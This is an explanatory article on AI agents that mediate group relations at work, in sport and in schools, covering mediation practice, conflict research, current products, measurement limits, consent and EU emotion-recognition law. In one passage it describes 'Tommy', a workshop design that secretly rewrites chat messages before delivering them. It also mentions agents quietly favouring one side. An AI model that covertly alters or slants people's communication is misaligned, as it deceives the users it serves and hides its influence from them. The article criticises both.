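# Artificial agents as social mediators in workplaces, sports and schools: where they help a group and where they harm it

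## What an artificial social mediator is and where the idea came from

An artificial social mediator is a software agent or robot that tries to change how the people in a group deal with one another. An ordinary AI assistant, by contrast, helps one person with a task. A mediator may be a chatbot in a team's message channel, a voice in a meeting or a small robot on a table. Most current mediators use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can hold a conversation.

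Suppose three colleagues, Priya, Tom and Marta, deliver a report to a client two days late. Tom writes in the team's chat that Marta changed the outline on Monday without telling anyone. Marta replies that Tom would have known if he read his messages. Priya, who had to wait for both of them, has stopped writing. What could an artificial agent in the chat do?

The agent could facilitate, which means helping the group discuss and decide. It might post a summary of what the three agreed the week before, ask what the client still needs and invite Priya to give her view. It could mediate the dispute, perhaps by talking with Tom and Marta separately, and help them reach an agreement about announcing changes, without imposing one. It could give feedback, for instance that two people wrote nearly all of the week's messages and that four of Priya's questions went unanswered. Or it could adjudicate,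 by declaring that the delay was Marta's fault and that she owes the client an apology.

Human dispute practice clearly separates mediation from adjudication. Arbitration is the usual private form of adjudication, and SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, defines it as a process in which a neutral third party imposes a final, binding decision. In mediation, the neutral party only helps the disputants reach a voluntary resolution. A chatbot can seldom impose a binding decision, but if the team's manager reads the channel, the chatbot's statement about who was at fault may still have the effect of a verdict.

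### The human practice behind the word

Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers on disputes, describes workplace mediation in *What mediation is and how it can help* as a voluntary, confidential and usually non-binding way to mend relationships. The mediator does not judge who was right. Mediation suits communication problems, personality clashes and broken relationships, but generally not disputes about pay or dismissal. An Acas mediator usually meets everyone separately and then brings them together. The outcome can be modest, such as an acknowledgement of the other person's view or a promise to share the work more fairly.

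The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, describe the duties in more detail, though they have the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts them. The first principle is self-determination, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome, including who mediates and whether to leave. Mediators must be impartial, or neutral, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and must withdraw if they cannot be. They may not disclose what a party says in a private session unless that party consents. They also may not take on a second role in the same dispute, such as deciding it, without explaining the implications to the parties and getting their consent.

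Some of these duties are hard to reconcile with software that an employer has installed. Tom did not choose the agent in the channel and may have no way to leave. The standards also forbid a mediator from undermining self-determination to raise settlement rates, and a vendor would want to advertise a high settlement rate.

Mediators disagree about how much they should contribute to the substance of a dispute. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) sorts them on a grid by how they see their role (facilitative or evaluative) and how broadly they define the problem. Riskin's descriptions, as quoted in the dispute-resolution periodical *Alternatives*, say that a facilitative mediator helps people talk, often by asking questions, and leaves the decision to them. An evaluative mediator predicts what a court would do or proposes a solution. With Tom and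 Marta, a facilitative agent would ask each what they needed to know on Monday and when. An evaluative agent would suggest a rule, perhaps that any change of outline goes to all three people the same day.

The distinction has critics on both sides. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) argued that evaluation by a neutral third party should not be called mediation, even if mixed processes are sometimes useful. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a mediator's 2021 blog post published by Wolters Kluwer, doubts that asking questions is as neutral as facilitative mediators suppose. A question that tests whether a party is being realistic implies that the party is not, and a mediator who asks one side more of these questions than the other is applying pressure without stating an opinion. The same objection applies to chatbots, since an agent told never to take sides can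 still favor one through its choice of questions.

The same post reports that an American Bar Association task force reviewed the empirical studies and found that no particular intervention had a consistent effect. *Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that theories of mediation mostly describe what mediators do and do not predict what will work. Designers are therefore modelling artificial mediators on human mediators, who cannot yet say which interventions help in which situations.

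### What groups quarrel about, and what holds them together

The quarrel over the late report combines several conflicts. The dispute over whether the report needed the extra chapter is a task conflict, a disagreement about the work. The dispute over who should have told whom about the change is a process conflict, a disagreement about who does what and how. Tom's belief that Marta is high-handed is a relationship conflict, friction between people. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun add status conflict, a struggle over rank within the team.

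Yuan and colleagues pooled 268 samples of teams and found that all four kinds of conflict are associated with worse performance. On a scale where zero means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, the average correlation was −0.09 for task conflict, −0.28 for relationship conflict, −0.33 for process conflict and −0.38 for status conflict. They estimate that the true correlation for task conflict runs from −0.48 to +0.30 in the middle 80% of settings, so in some settings the teams that argue more about the work do better. An agent that dampens every disagreement would therefore sometimes remove something useful. Because these are correlations, poor performance may cause conflict as well as result from it. The kinds of conflict also tend to occur together (correlations between them run from 0.49 to 0.79), which makes it hard for a person or a machine to tell which one a team has.

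Cohesion is how strongly members are drawn to one another and to the group's task. *Identity leadership and cohesion in elite sport* gives the usual definition in sports research, a tendency to "stick together and remain united" to pursue the group's objectives or satisfy members' emotional needs. Researchers often divide cohesion into two types, as *Exploring employees' beliefs regarding the potential benefits of virtual worlds* does: task cohesion, based on a shared goal, and social cohesion, based on personal ties.

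Psychological safety is the members' belief that they can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished for it. Edmondson (1999) introduced the concept for teams in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which was associated with better performance. In a passage that Boston University's *Psychological Safety* quotes, Edmondson warned against confusing psychological safety with cohesion, because a close-knit group can become less willing to disagree. If Priya keeps quiet to preserve the peace, the team may look cohesive but lack psychological safety, and an agent that measures its success by friendly messages would miss the problem.

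### The proposal of Hamada and Kanai

In March 2022 Hamada and Kanai, two researchers at the Tokyo company Araya, proposed in *AI Agents for Facilitating Social Interactions and Wellbeing* that artificial agents should take up this sort of work in many parts of social life. They started from the finding that good relationships matter a great deal to wellbeing, yet nearly all the "wellbeing AI" they knew of dealt with people one at a time. They sorted these systems by whether they address an individual or a group, and by whether they only analyse or also intervene.

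| | Analysis | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Estimating depression risk from genes; screening social media posts for signs of mental illness | Woebot, a therapy chatbot; Welbot, a chatbot that prompts office workers to sit less |
| Group | Recognising a group's emotion from images, sound or video | Sunny, a chatbot for positive messages among friends; several aids to group discussion |

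Artificial social mediators belong in the bottom right cell, which had few examples. Hamada and Kanai also noticed that few systems fell into both group cells. Some programs could estimate a group's mood, and other agents could talk to a group.

The proposed remedy, the relational approach, has two versions. In one, the agent analyses the group as a whole, for example its total talking time, and addresses everybody. In the other, it analyses the ties between pairs of members and acts on a particular tie or person. For example, when someone holds back in a discussion, a good human chair might ask a colleague who knows that person well to draw them in, and an agent could do the same.

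The pairwise version is more demanding, since a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for Priya, Tom and Marta but 55 for a football team of 11. Hamada and Kanai thought the computers of 2022 could probably handle a group of a few members. The larger problem may be social, because an agent that acts on ties needs a record of who gets on with whom, and most people would not want their employer to hold that.

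The paper covers sports and workplace applications in about a sentence each. In sports, an agent could strengthen a team's engagement by giving analysis or feedback on its performance. At work, it could mediate conflicts between members and help their discussions.

Hamada and Kanai discuss three worries at greater length. The first is fairness, including whether an agent would treat every tie in a group equally and respect different cultures' ideas of wellbeing. They add that administrators may introduce an agent to raise engagement, which can end in burnout. The second is privacy, which covers both the storage and disclosure of conversations and the group's autonomy. They argue that members themselves should decide which analyses and interventions are permissible. The third is whether an agent is appropriate at all. If working conditions are bad, changing them may matter more than adding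 an agent to help people bear them. In a later summary, *AI agents for facilitating social interactions and wellbeing*, Hamada (2023) wrote more bluntly about the political risks, saying that such mediation could extend surveillance and that developers could bias an agent to benefit certain groups.

All this was a proposal, and the paper included no experiment. Hamada concedes in a summary that the literature lacked actual applications. The only agent the paper cites as benefiting group wellbeing is Sunny, which worked with groups of four.

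### From hidden operators to language models

Research on agents in groups was young in October 2019, when specialists met at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. The programme for the meeting, *Social Agents for Teamwork and Group Interactions* (2019), observed that existing work focused mostly on one person with one agent.

Early experiments often used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden person controls an agent that participants take to be autonomous. People also controlled the avatars in most of the remote-learning studies that Hamada and Kanai surveyed. With a hidden operator, researchers don't have to build an agent that can perceive what is going on among several people at once, which Weisswange and colleagues still counted among the key challenges in 2024. Such an experiment can show how people respond to a well-timed intervention, but not that a machine would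 time it well.

Meanwhile, researchers built more of these robots, including Micbot, a robotic microphone from 2019, and a 2020 robot that admitted its own mistakes in front of human teammates. Weisswange and colleagues reviewed 1,633 publications and found 89 distinct concepts for robots that deliberately influence how a group interacts. They sorted these concepts into 11 approaches.

Chatbots were a cheaper option. The earlier ones followed fixed rules, such as prompting a member who had written little or warning that time was short. *Bot in the Bunch* (2020) described a bot meant to make group chats more efficient and participation more even, and BlahBlahBot (2021) used machine learning to suggest conversation topics to strangers. Bots of this generation could count messages far more easily than they could follow an argument between members.

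LLMs changed that, because they can respond to what people write. The new difficulty was getting them to stay quiet when they should. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, which announced a pilot that put the chatbot into conversations among several people, reports that the company taught it to follow the flow of the conversation and decide when to respond. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat since July 9, 2026. OpenAI still offers agents for businesses, which can work inside the workplace chat service Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* explain that whoever builds such an agent chooses whether it answers only when someone mentions it or also joins in on later messages in the thread.

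### What the products do in late 2026

A prominent example in meetings is Facilitator, an agent in Microsoft Teams. According to Microsoft, it takes notes that everyone can edit, summarises decisions and open questions, answers questions in the chat, tracks the agenda and runs a countdown timer. If it detects no agenda, it prompts the participants to define their goals. It also tags absent colleagues whose names keep coming up. Microsoft's list of functions does not include settling conflict or inviting quiet members to speak. Only organisers and presenters can switch Facilitator on or off during a meeting, so any other attendee who objects has to ask one of them.

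In February 2027, Microsoft's Facilitator agent will begin monitoring meeting conversations for unanswered questions and posting answers from the web without being asked, according to *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026), a notice to administrators last updated on November 12. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting.

Microsoft's researchers have also looked at mediation. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft Research described a way to score how much the parties agree at each step of a discussion, which shows how an AI mediator's interventions affect agreement. This is a research tool, and Facilitator's listed functions include nothing like it.

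The American start-up Dyspute.ai does call its agent, Adri, a mediator. The company's founder, Renee Jackson, explained the process in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. Each party first chats privately with Adri about what happened and what a resolution would look like. Adri then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement, so that the parties don't manoeuvre over who moves first. The parties vote on the proposal and can see each other's votes but not each other's comments. They then go on to revised proposals or direct counteroffers.

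In Riskin's terms this is largely evaluative mediation, because the agent drafts the settlement, although Adri does not predict how a court would rule. The company's announcement, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, says that one supplier of contracts for start-ups now names Dyspute.ai as its default mediation provider, with arbitration by another firm if the parties do not settle. People who sign such a contract accept the mediator before any dispute arises.

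The first version of Adri, in March 2025, ran without any human involvement. Many testers wanted a human involved, so since the relaunch in January 2026 human mediation providers have been able to watch the cases and step in. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that the human overseer "can see literally everything", including the private comments. Whether this access fits the confidentiality of a private session depends on what the parties understood and agreed to when they typed. Jackson did not expect much case data until the autumn of 2026.

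Adri is meant for low-value disputes between two parties, such as those over withheld deposits or missing refunds. It is not designed for three people who have to go on working together, though employers could use help with such conflicts. Pinsent Masons' *UK employers turn to mediation as Acas urges action on workplace conflict* cites Acas research in which a third of workplaces lacked the mediation skills they needed. A manager who wants an agent for Priya, Tom and Marta will probably have to build one from a general-purpose model.

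Tracey Franklin, chief people and digital technology officer at the drug maker Moderna, has built a tool that looks similar. Franklin told a conference in 2025 about loading colleagues' personality profiles into a customised version of ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Franklin uses it to predict how members of the executive team will react to a proposal and to plan how to reconcile two of them before a conflict begins. The tool is meant to keep peace in the group, but it advises one person about the others, who take no part in the conversation.

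## Judging whether a group needs a mediator, and of what kind

Before anyone builds an agent for Priya, Tom and Marta, somebody should find out why the report was late. Tom and Marta may no longer trust each other, in which case an agent that helps them talk might do some good. If instead the client moved the deadline twice and three people had the work of five, the agent would mostly take up time they don't have.

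Diagnosing a group's problem can take four steps. The first is to establish what is wrong, and the second is to find out whether the cause lies in the group's relations or in its working conditions. The third is to decide whether anyone should intervene. If so, the last step is to decide whether the mediator should be a person, an agent or both.

### Finding the cause

The two sides of a dispute often disagree about what kind of dispute it is. In *Workplace mediation the participant experience*, a study of 25 British cases, about half the cases involved an allegation of bullying or unfair treatment made after the other party had tried to manage the person's performance or raise concerns about it. One side saw bullying where the other saw a performance problem, and both descriptions could be partly true. Whoever assesses the dispute should therefore hear each side separately and look at what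 happened. For the late report, that means checking the original outline, Marta's change on Monday, and how many hours each of the three had for the work.

A rough way to check whether working conditions caused a conflict is to imagine three other people in the same jobs. If they would probably have quarrelled too, the group needs more time, more staff or a clear rule about who may change an outline, and a manager has to provide it. If Tom gets on with everyone except Marta, their relationship is the more likely cause.

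### Whether to intervene, and who should do it

The usual British advice, given by Acas (2010), is to try to resolve a problem informally first and, if that fails, to start mediation as soon as possible, before things get worse. In *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?*, Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2023) describe some human mediators who let a conflict unfold, kept bystanders out of it and held a debriefing afterwards, which improved relations in the group. The researchers suggest that some conflicts are best resolved by the people involved.

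A group that has already agreed seldom needs an agent. If Tom and Marta have settled that she will announce changes by noon, a chatbot that asks about "remaining tensions" may restart the argument. In their later review of robot mediators, Weisswange and colleagues note that a mediator can make a group aware of conflicts it would otherwise have missed. This is useful if Priya has been keeping quiet about something important, but a nuisance if the matter was trivial. Someone she trusts can find out which by asking her privately.

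Harassment is a stronger reason to keep an agent out. *Workplace mediation*, by the law firm Weightmans, advises employers against mediation where an employee reports serious harassment or discrimination, such as sexual harassment or racist abuse. Allegations of theft, fraud or violence call for a formal investigation and possibly the police. Acas does list bullying and harassment among the problems mediation can resolve, so British guidance does not rule out human mediators in every such case. The rule for agents should be stricter. Mediation invites both sides to give something up, and nobody should have to bargain for harassment to stop. A chatbot also cannot interview witnesses or protect the person who complained.

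Large differences of power are harder to judge. Weightmans urges caution about them, while Weisswange and colleagues count balancing power among a mediator's proper roles. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what the powerful person controls. When a director talks too much in a brainstorming session, an agent can invite others to speak with little risk. But if the director also decides whether to renew Priya's contract, she may accept any settlement the agent helps to draft. It also matters whether the agent belongs to one member, the whole group or their boss, a question that Weisswange and colleagues found robot designers had not addressed.

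This leaves fairly few cases where an agent is worth trying. The group's problem should lie in how members communicate, and most of that communication should take place where software can record it. A badly judged message should do little harm. Members should want the agent and be able to switch it off, and a named person should be ready to take over.

It is often best to divide the work between a person and an agent. *(AI)ming For Harmony* (Chen, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yeju Choi in which people accepted AI help with preparing and documenting a mediation but resisted it during emotionally sensitive phases. With this division, a colleague from another team would talk with Tom and Marta, and an agent would keep the list of outline changes and unanswered questions.

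### Six roles of a mediator

The word "mediator" covers several jobs, and someone who wants an artificial mediator has to choose among them. Weisswange and colleagues collected 25 videos of groups to see what human mediators do, analysed them in a two-day workshop, and identified six roles.

| Role | Where it fits | What human mediators do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating discussion | A meeting, often of 3 to 8 people, with a shared goal and different opinions | Thank contributors, return to the topic, ask a silly question when talk stalls | Balance of speaking time; satisfaction with the result |
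| Resolving conflict | A quarrel that may spread | Stand between the two people, name an aggressive remark, suggest a break | Feelings of disputants and bystanders; later cohesion |
| Team building and coaching | A lasting team, before or after an event | Give a speech, tell a story about two members, gather a huddle | Trust and shared understanding over months |
| Inclusion | A newcomer or a member left at the edge | Turn towards the person, change to a casual subject, give them a clear task | How far the person identifies with the group |
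| Group formation and matchmaking | People who do not know one another | Introduce those with a common interest, arrange the seats | Whether they go on talking |
| Balancing power | A group in which rank keeps people quiet | Play a light game first, voice the opinions of weaker members | Signs of dominance; how well members understand one another |

The roles are meant to strengthen good relations, correct relations that have gone wrong, or create them where there are none. Tom and Marta's relationship needs correcting. A football coach before a match mostly wants to strengthen relations within the team, and a teacher with a new class has to create relations among the students.

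The evidence behind the list is thin, because the researchers chose the clips by their own judgement and took some from films. The clips show a range of things a mediator might do, but not how often mediators do them or which ones work. The list can still help a reader notice that a product called a "team mediator" may perform only one of the six roles, usually the first.

Choosing a role also means choosing what to improve. Weisswange and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot advised groups playing a collaborative game. Advice aimed at performance improved the groups' performance, while advice aimed at balanced participation improved their cohesion instead. A manager who wants both may not get them from the same kind of advice.

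### What robot research has covered

Weisswange and colleagues' review of 89 concepts for robot mediators provides a more formal way to think about the choice. It adapts a standard model from group research, which divides a group's activity into inputs, processes and outputs. The inputs include the members' skills, their existing relationships, the task and the time available. The processes are what happens while they interact, such as who answers whom. The outputs are the quality of the work and any changes in individuals (such as their satisfaction) or in the group (such as its cohesion). These outputs become inputs to the group's next activity, so Tom's resentment over this report will still be there when the three start another.

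The researchers added the mediator to this model. Its role, abilities and relation to the members shape what it does, and it can change the outputs only through the group's processes. It may intervene in the task (by structuring the agenda), the interaction (by inviting someone to speak) or the context (by lightening the mood).

The 11 approaches that the researchers distinguished cover much more than conflict:

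- Helping with a task: fostering collaboration, moderating decisions and facilitating the search for ideas.
- Dealing with the interaction at hand: managing conflict, improving mood, establishing norms and increasing mutual understanding.
- Developing people and groups: supporting learning, building teams, forming new groups and including outsiders.

Research published by September 2023, when the search for papers ended, covered different groups and situations very unevenly. Half of the concepts were for pairs of people. Thirty-six of the 89 timed the robot's interventions by a fixed schedule or the progress of the task, regardless of what was happening between the members. About 14% had the robot respond to uneven participation, and about 10% to a conflict. None had it respond to the emotions of an individual or the group, and none dealt with a group in competition, which is a serious gap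 for anyone considering a robot mediator for a sports team. Nearly all the concepts were designed without regard to culture.

The testing was uneven too. Forty-nine concepts had been tested with users in a laboratory experiment and ten in a trial close to the intended setting. A hidden person controlled the robot in 20 of the laboratory studies. A fifth of the experiments did not match the concept they were supposed to test, mostly because the designers had an established team in mind but recruited strangers, often students. Long-term studies were rare, and 18% of the research groups that ran user tests had no control group. Only 24 reported significant effects. Language models do not solve the problems of missing control groups and results from strangers who never meet again.

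### What people want from an AI in a conflict

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people, 12 in Germany and 16 in Japan, what sort of help they would accept. In five workshops of about three hours each, small groups imagined a work team in 2035 and a conflict within it, then designed an AI teammate to help resolve the conflict. The participants produced ten designs and wrote down their hopes and fears about them.

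The designs intervene in very different ways. Roland, from a German workshop, shows a person who has criticised a colleague how the quarrel might develop after different responses. Omaga-chan, from Japan, tells a joke when a brainstorming session becomes heated. Ninomiya-kun, also from Japan, gathers information and writes summaries for a team whose release date does not match its progress. The summaries may make that mismatch clear to the team, but someone still has to change the date.

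The most troubling design is Tommy, which is also German. It works unseen in a chat service, rewriting each message to suit the recipient's sensitivities before delivering it. Tom would send an accusation and Marta would receive a mild request. They might well quarrel less, but each would be replying to words the other didn't write. Chen and colleagues recommend that such a system disclose when it changes someone's words.

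Participants at both sites wanted people to remain responsible for resolving disputes. They expected teams to authorise an agent explicitly, to be able to override it and reverse what it did, and to know who had triggered it and whose preferences it reflected. They also feared that a badly timed intervention could make things worse. From these responses, the researchers derived four things for a designer to adjust: when the agent steps in, how it explains itself, whose norms of politeness and directness it follows, and how its behaviour changes with feedback. They suggest that the team set the triggers for intervening, such as repeated disagreement or a long silence after a dispute.

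In Germany, participants' notes about hopes mostly concerned benefits for people and the team (21 of 29), while in Japan just over half concerned better processes and performance (14 of 27). German participants worried most about harm to relationships and workplace culture (15 of 31 notes about fears), while the Japanese notes more often concerned loss of control during a live discussion (8 of 25) and data protection. Three of the four German designs were mediators or supporters, and four of the six Japanese designs were tools or analysts.

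This evidence is too weak to justify configuring an agent by nationality. The German participants were 25 on average and mostly students, while the Japanese participants were almost 40 on average and mostly mid-career professionals, so age or work experience could explain the differences just as well. Two coders also agreed only moderately on how to classify the notes, scoring 0.61 for hopes and 0.56 for fears on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

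Chen and colleagues also conclude that German participants leaned towards an unobtrusive AI and Japanese participants towards an embodied one that intervenes briefly. Their own classification gives little support for the German preference, since half the designs from each group are visible agents (two of four German, three of six Japanese). The workshops are better evidence of what both groups demanded than of this difference. But participants were imagining an agent, and they may react differently to a real one during a real argument.

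### Counting turns, and what the count misses

An agent needs a way to measure a group's relations before it can act on them. *Modeling Group Dynamics for Personalized Robot-Mediated Interactions* (Javed and Jamali, 2023) surveys the methods. To estimate who dominates a group, researchers use speaking time, loudness, pitch, gestures and gaze (dominant people look less at others while listening to them). Speech is the better indicator in adults and non-verbal behaviour in children, so a measure that works in an office may fail in a primary school. To estimate cohesion, they use pauses and overlaps between speaking turns, body movement and questionnaires.

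Participation is the easiest thing to count. Suppose that in a 15-turn discussion Tom speaks 8 times, Marta 5 times and Priya twice. The mean is 5 turns. The variance, a common measure of spread, is the average squared distance from that mean:

((8 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (2 − 5)²) / 3 = (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6

If each of them speaks 5 times, the variance is 0. An agent could track the variance and invite Priya to speak when it rises.

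The variance of turns depends on the length of the discussion as well as on how evenly turns are shared. In a discussion twice as long, with turns of 16, 10 and 4, everyone has the same share as before but the variance is 24. Meetings of different lengths can be compared by dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean, which gives 0.49 in both cases. Neither figure measures how long people talk. If Tom's five turns last a minute each and Priya's five last four seconds each, the variance of turns is still 0, though he has talked for five minutes and she for 20 seconds.

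Equal speaking time would not prove equal influence. Priya could make five proposals that nobody takes up, while Marta settles the decision with one sentence because she controls the budget. Assessing influence would require tracing whose suggestions changed the decision and asking members whether they felt free to disagree. A quiet member may also be content, or may have needed only two turns to say everything necessary.

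Weisswange and colleagues call participation balance a proxy because it may accompany a good outcome but is not one itself. About 80% of the robot concepts in their review had proxies among their goals, and 17 had no other goal. One experiment they reviewed compared a meeting facilitator with a face on a screen to one that was only a loudspeaker. The face made participation more even, but the researchers found no significant effect on consensus, decision time or satisfaction with the choice.

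Acting on the count can also do harm. Javed and Jamali argue that prompting a quiet student may help in a healthy group but puts pressure on a shy one when others are domineering. In that case, they would have the robot work on the domineering students, for example by rephrasing a harsh comment so that it adds something to the discussion. Many models identify only the most or least dominant person, which is too little information to choose between these responses.

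### Reading emotion from words

Emotion is harder to measure than speaking turns. Some systems estimate each person's emotion, often from the face, and combine the estimates, while others classify the whole scene. Javed and Jamali point out that methods built around individuals can miss interactions between people. Averaging does miss them, and it would rate the group as calm if Tom were furious and Marta delighted.

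Chat agents must judge emotion from words alone. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 does this, as part of an experiment on mediated refund disputes. The model divided each message among several emotions and a neutral category. For 50 messages written by human participants, 255 paid online raters did the same, with about five ratings per message. The researchers then correlated the model's scores with the average human ratings (1 would be a perfect match).

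| Emotion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 0.39 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

For anger, the two sets of scores share about a third of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. That may be enough for comparing average anger over many conversations, but it is a weak basis for telling Tom that he is angry. The correlations for sadness and fear are statistically indistinguishable from zero. People arguing about a refund probably express little fear, which makes it difficult to test. The model might do better on other material, but this would need checking before anyone relied on it.

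The sample also left out messages that the model had scored as entirely neutral, so the test provides little evidence about emotions the model missed altogether. The raters judged what a message expressed, which can differ from what its writer felt. Hale and Gratch, whose participants all lived in the United States, add that language models may interpret emotion from an overly Western perspective.

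A model's weakness in detecting fear matters for a group like Priya's, because fear of speaking up is what a manager would most like to know about. Someone who is afraid may write nothing for the model to score. Anger is usually obvious to her colleagues without software.

### Software that looks for bullying managers

Vendors including Smarsh and Global Relay market tools to employers that use language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026). IBM describes a similar detector that the Japanese company Sanwa Comtec developed for a workplace chat service. It issues an alert when a conversation looks like harassment.

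How far to trust an alert depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is. Take an invented company with 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Of the 20 hostile conversations, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 harmless conversations, it flags 49.

That makes 67 alerts, of which 18, or 27%, are correct. The other 49 would put people under suspicion who had done nothing hostile in the conversation at issue. In a company where 200 of the 1,000 conversations were hostile, the same detector would produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% would be correct. The share rises because more of the conversations are hostile, not because the detector is better.

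The detector in the first company classifies 949 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Human Resources Director that employers should instead ask vendors for false positive and false negative rates, ideally with outside verification, and check whether the tool works equally well for legally protected groups. Employers should also ask how many of the test conversations were hostile, because if half were, any detector's alerts will look more reliable in the test than they will be at work.

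To sees two advantages in the software. It can follow a manager's messages over years and across many subordinates, and it covers private exchanges that colleagues never see. A pattern across several people is better evidence than a single message, but it is not conclusive, because the detector may repeat the same error. If it mistakes one manager's blunt style for hostility, it will probably do so every week. Even if the errors were random, a manager with 100 harmless conversations would get five false alerts on average.

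The tools also miss anything that happens in person without a transcript, and they have no record of the history of a relationship. Harsh words may be bullying, a legitimate limit or a joke between friends. The output would therefore be suitable for a first sorting of cases that humans then review. The reviewer needs more than the flagged message, since many disputes are about whether a manager was bullying someone or dealing with poor work.

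Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, expects staff to accept such monitoring if they already trust their employer and to see it as "Big Brother" if they do not. A detector may therefore do the most damage to morale in the companies that need it most. Hurley advises leaders to explain the system face to face and, ideally, to involve employees in designing it.

An employer also has to decide beforehand who will act on an alert. "Don't open a door you're not prepared to walk through," the lawyer Tracy Billows tells clients, as quoted in Seyfarth's *Bloomberg Quotes Tracy Billows on AI Workplace Monitoring Tools* (2026). If the reviewer finds a credible case of harassment, the case should go to someone with the authority to investigate, and a chatbot should not invite the two people to talk it over.

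## Consent, confidentiality and legal duties before an agent is brought in

Several questions need answers before an agent reads its first message, including who will act on an alert. Suppose the manager of Priya, Tom and Marta thinks an agent might help and wants it in their chat by Monday. All four should first have the same written answers to six questions.

| Question | A workable answer | What can happen without one |
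|---|---|---|
| Who does it work for? | The three members; the manager pays for it but gives it no private instructions | It also advises the manager on how to handle Tom |
| What does it read? | The project channel, from Monday onwards | It digs last year's quarrel out of the archive |
| What does it store? | Open questions and agreed changes, until the project ends | It builds up a record of who gets on with whom |
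| What does it repeat? | Nothing from a private chat, unless the writer has approved the exact words | Marta learns what Tom typed about her |
| Who may switch it off? | Any member, at once, without giving a reason | Priya stops writing in the channel instead |
| Who answers for its errors? | A named person, who corrects them in the channel | A wrong summary becomes the official version |

Telling a language model to keep private chats secret is not enough to guarantee the confidentiality people were promised. If Tom's private words are in the model's input, it can still use them when it answers Marta. It is safer to run each private conversation separately and pass on only text that the person who wrote it has approved.

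Products for workplace disputes often work openly for one side. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a tool that assesses grievances and dismissal claims, suggests next steps and drafts the employer's messages. Its co-founder, the litigator James Wollerman, wanted to give employers "a clear, upfront view of their legal position". *Leo HR launches AI assistant for workplace issues* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an assistant that guides managers through grievances and falling performance. It is fine for an employer to take advice, but the same agent should not also serve as a neutral helper in the team's chat, because employees would be confiding in the employer's adviser.

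### Why consent is weak, and how to strengthen it

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if a person gives it freely and can withdraw it. According to its preamble, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and employment is the standard example. An employee may agree to the agent because her contract is up for renewal. A footballer may agree because the coach who asks also picks the team, and a pupil because the teacher who asks also gives the marks.

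In a group, members also face pressure from colleagues to agree. If Tom and Marta say yes and Priya says no, everyone knows she blocked the plan, and she may look as if she has something to hide. Hamada and Kanai would require the members' permission, but that is also hard to arrange in a shared channel, because an agent that ignores Priya's messages will still read them whenever Tom quotes her.

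A collective agreement helps because a union or works council (an elected body of employees) can refuse without exposing any one person. Such a body can also negotiate terms that individuals seldom could, such as a ban on using the agent's records in disciplinary cases. But representatives can accept something that one member finds intolerable, so individuals still need a way out. Someone other than the manager could hold a secret vote before a short trial and keep the agent off unless everybody agrees. Those who decline should get the same help from a person about as quickly, because few people will feel they had a choice if the chatbot is available tonight and the human mediator in six weeks.

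### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and bans some uses outright. The original bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the unequal power in these places as the main reason for the ban. Lawmakers also doubted that the technology works reliably across cultures and situations.

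The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include an example close to an artificial social mediator. In it, software infers emotions from voices and faces in a hybrid team's video calls to raise social awareness and prevent conflict. The Commission considers this illegal, even though the purpose is benign.

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the Commission does not extend it to monitoring wellbeing, burnout or job satisfaction. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health. For instance, an employer could measure the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals but could not use the data to judge their work. The Commission also tolerates emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results never reach the personnel department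 or affect the employee's assessment.

Software may still register what anyone can see or hear, such as a smile or a raised voice, but inferring from it that someone is happy or angry is emotion recognition. An agent in a meeting could report that three people talked at once, but it could not infer from someone's voice that they were furious. Calling the inference an "angry attitude" instead of an emotion would not avoid the ban. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and cover contractors, trainees and volunteers, so a professional sports club almost certainly counts.

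### Does the ban reach a chatbot that reads only text?

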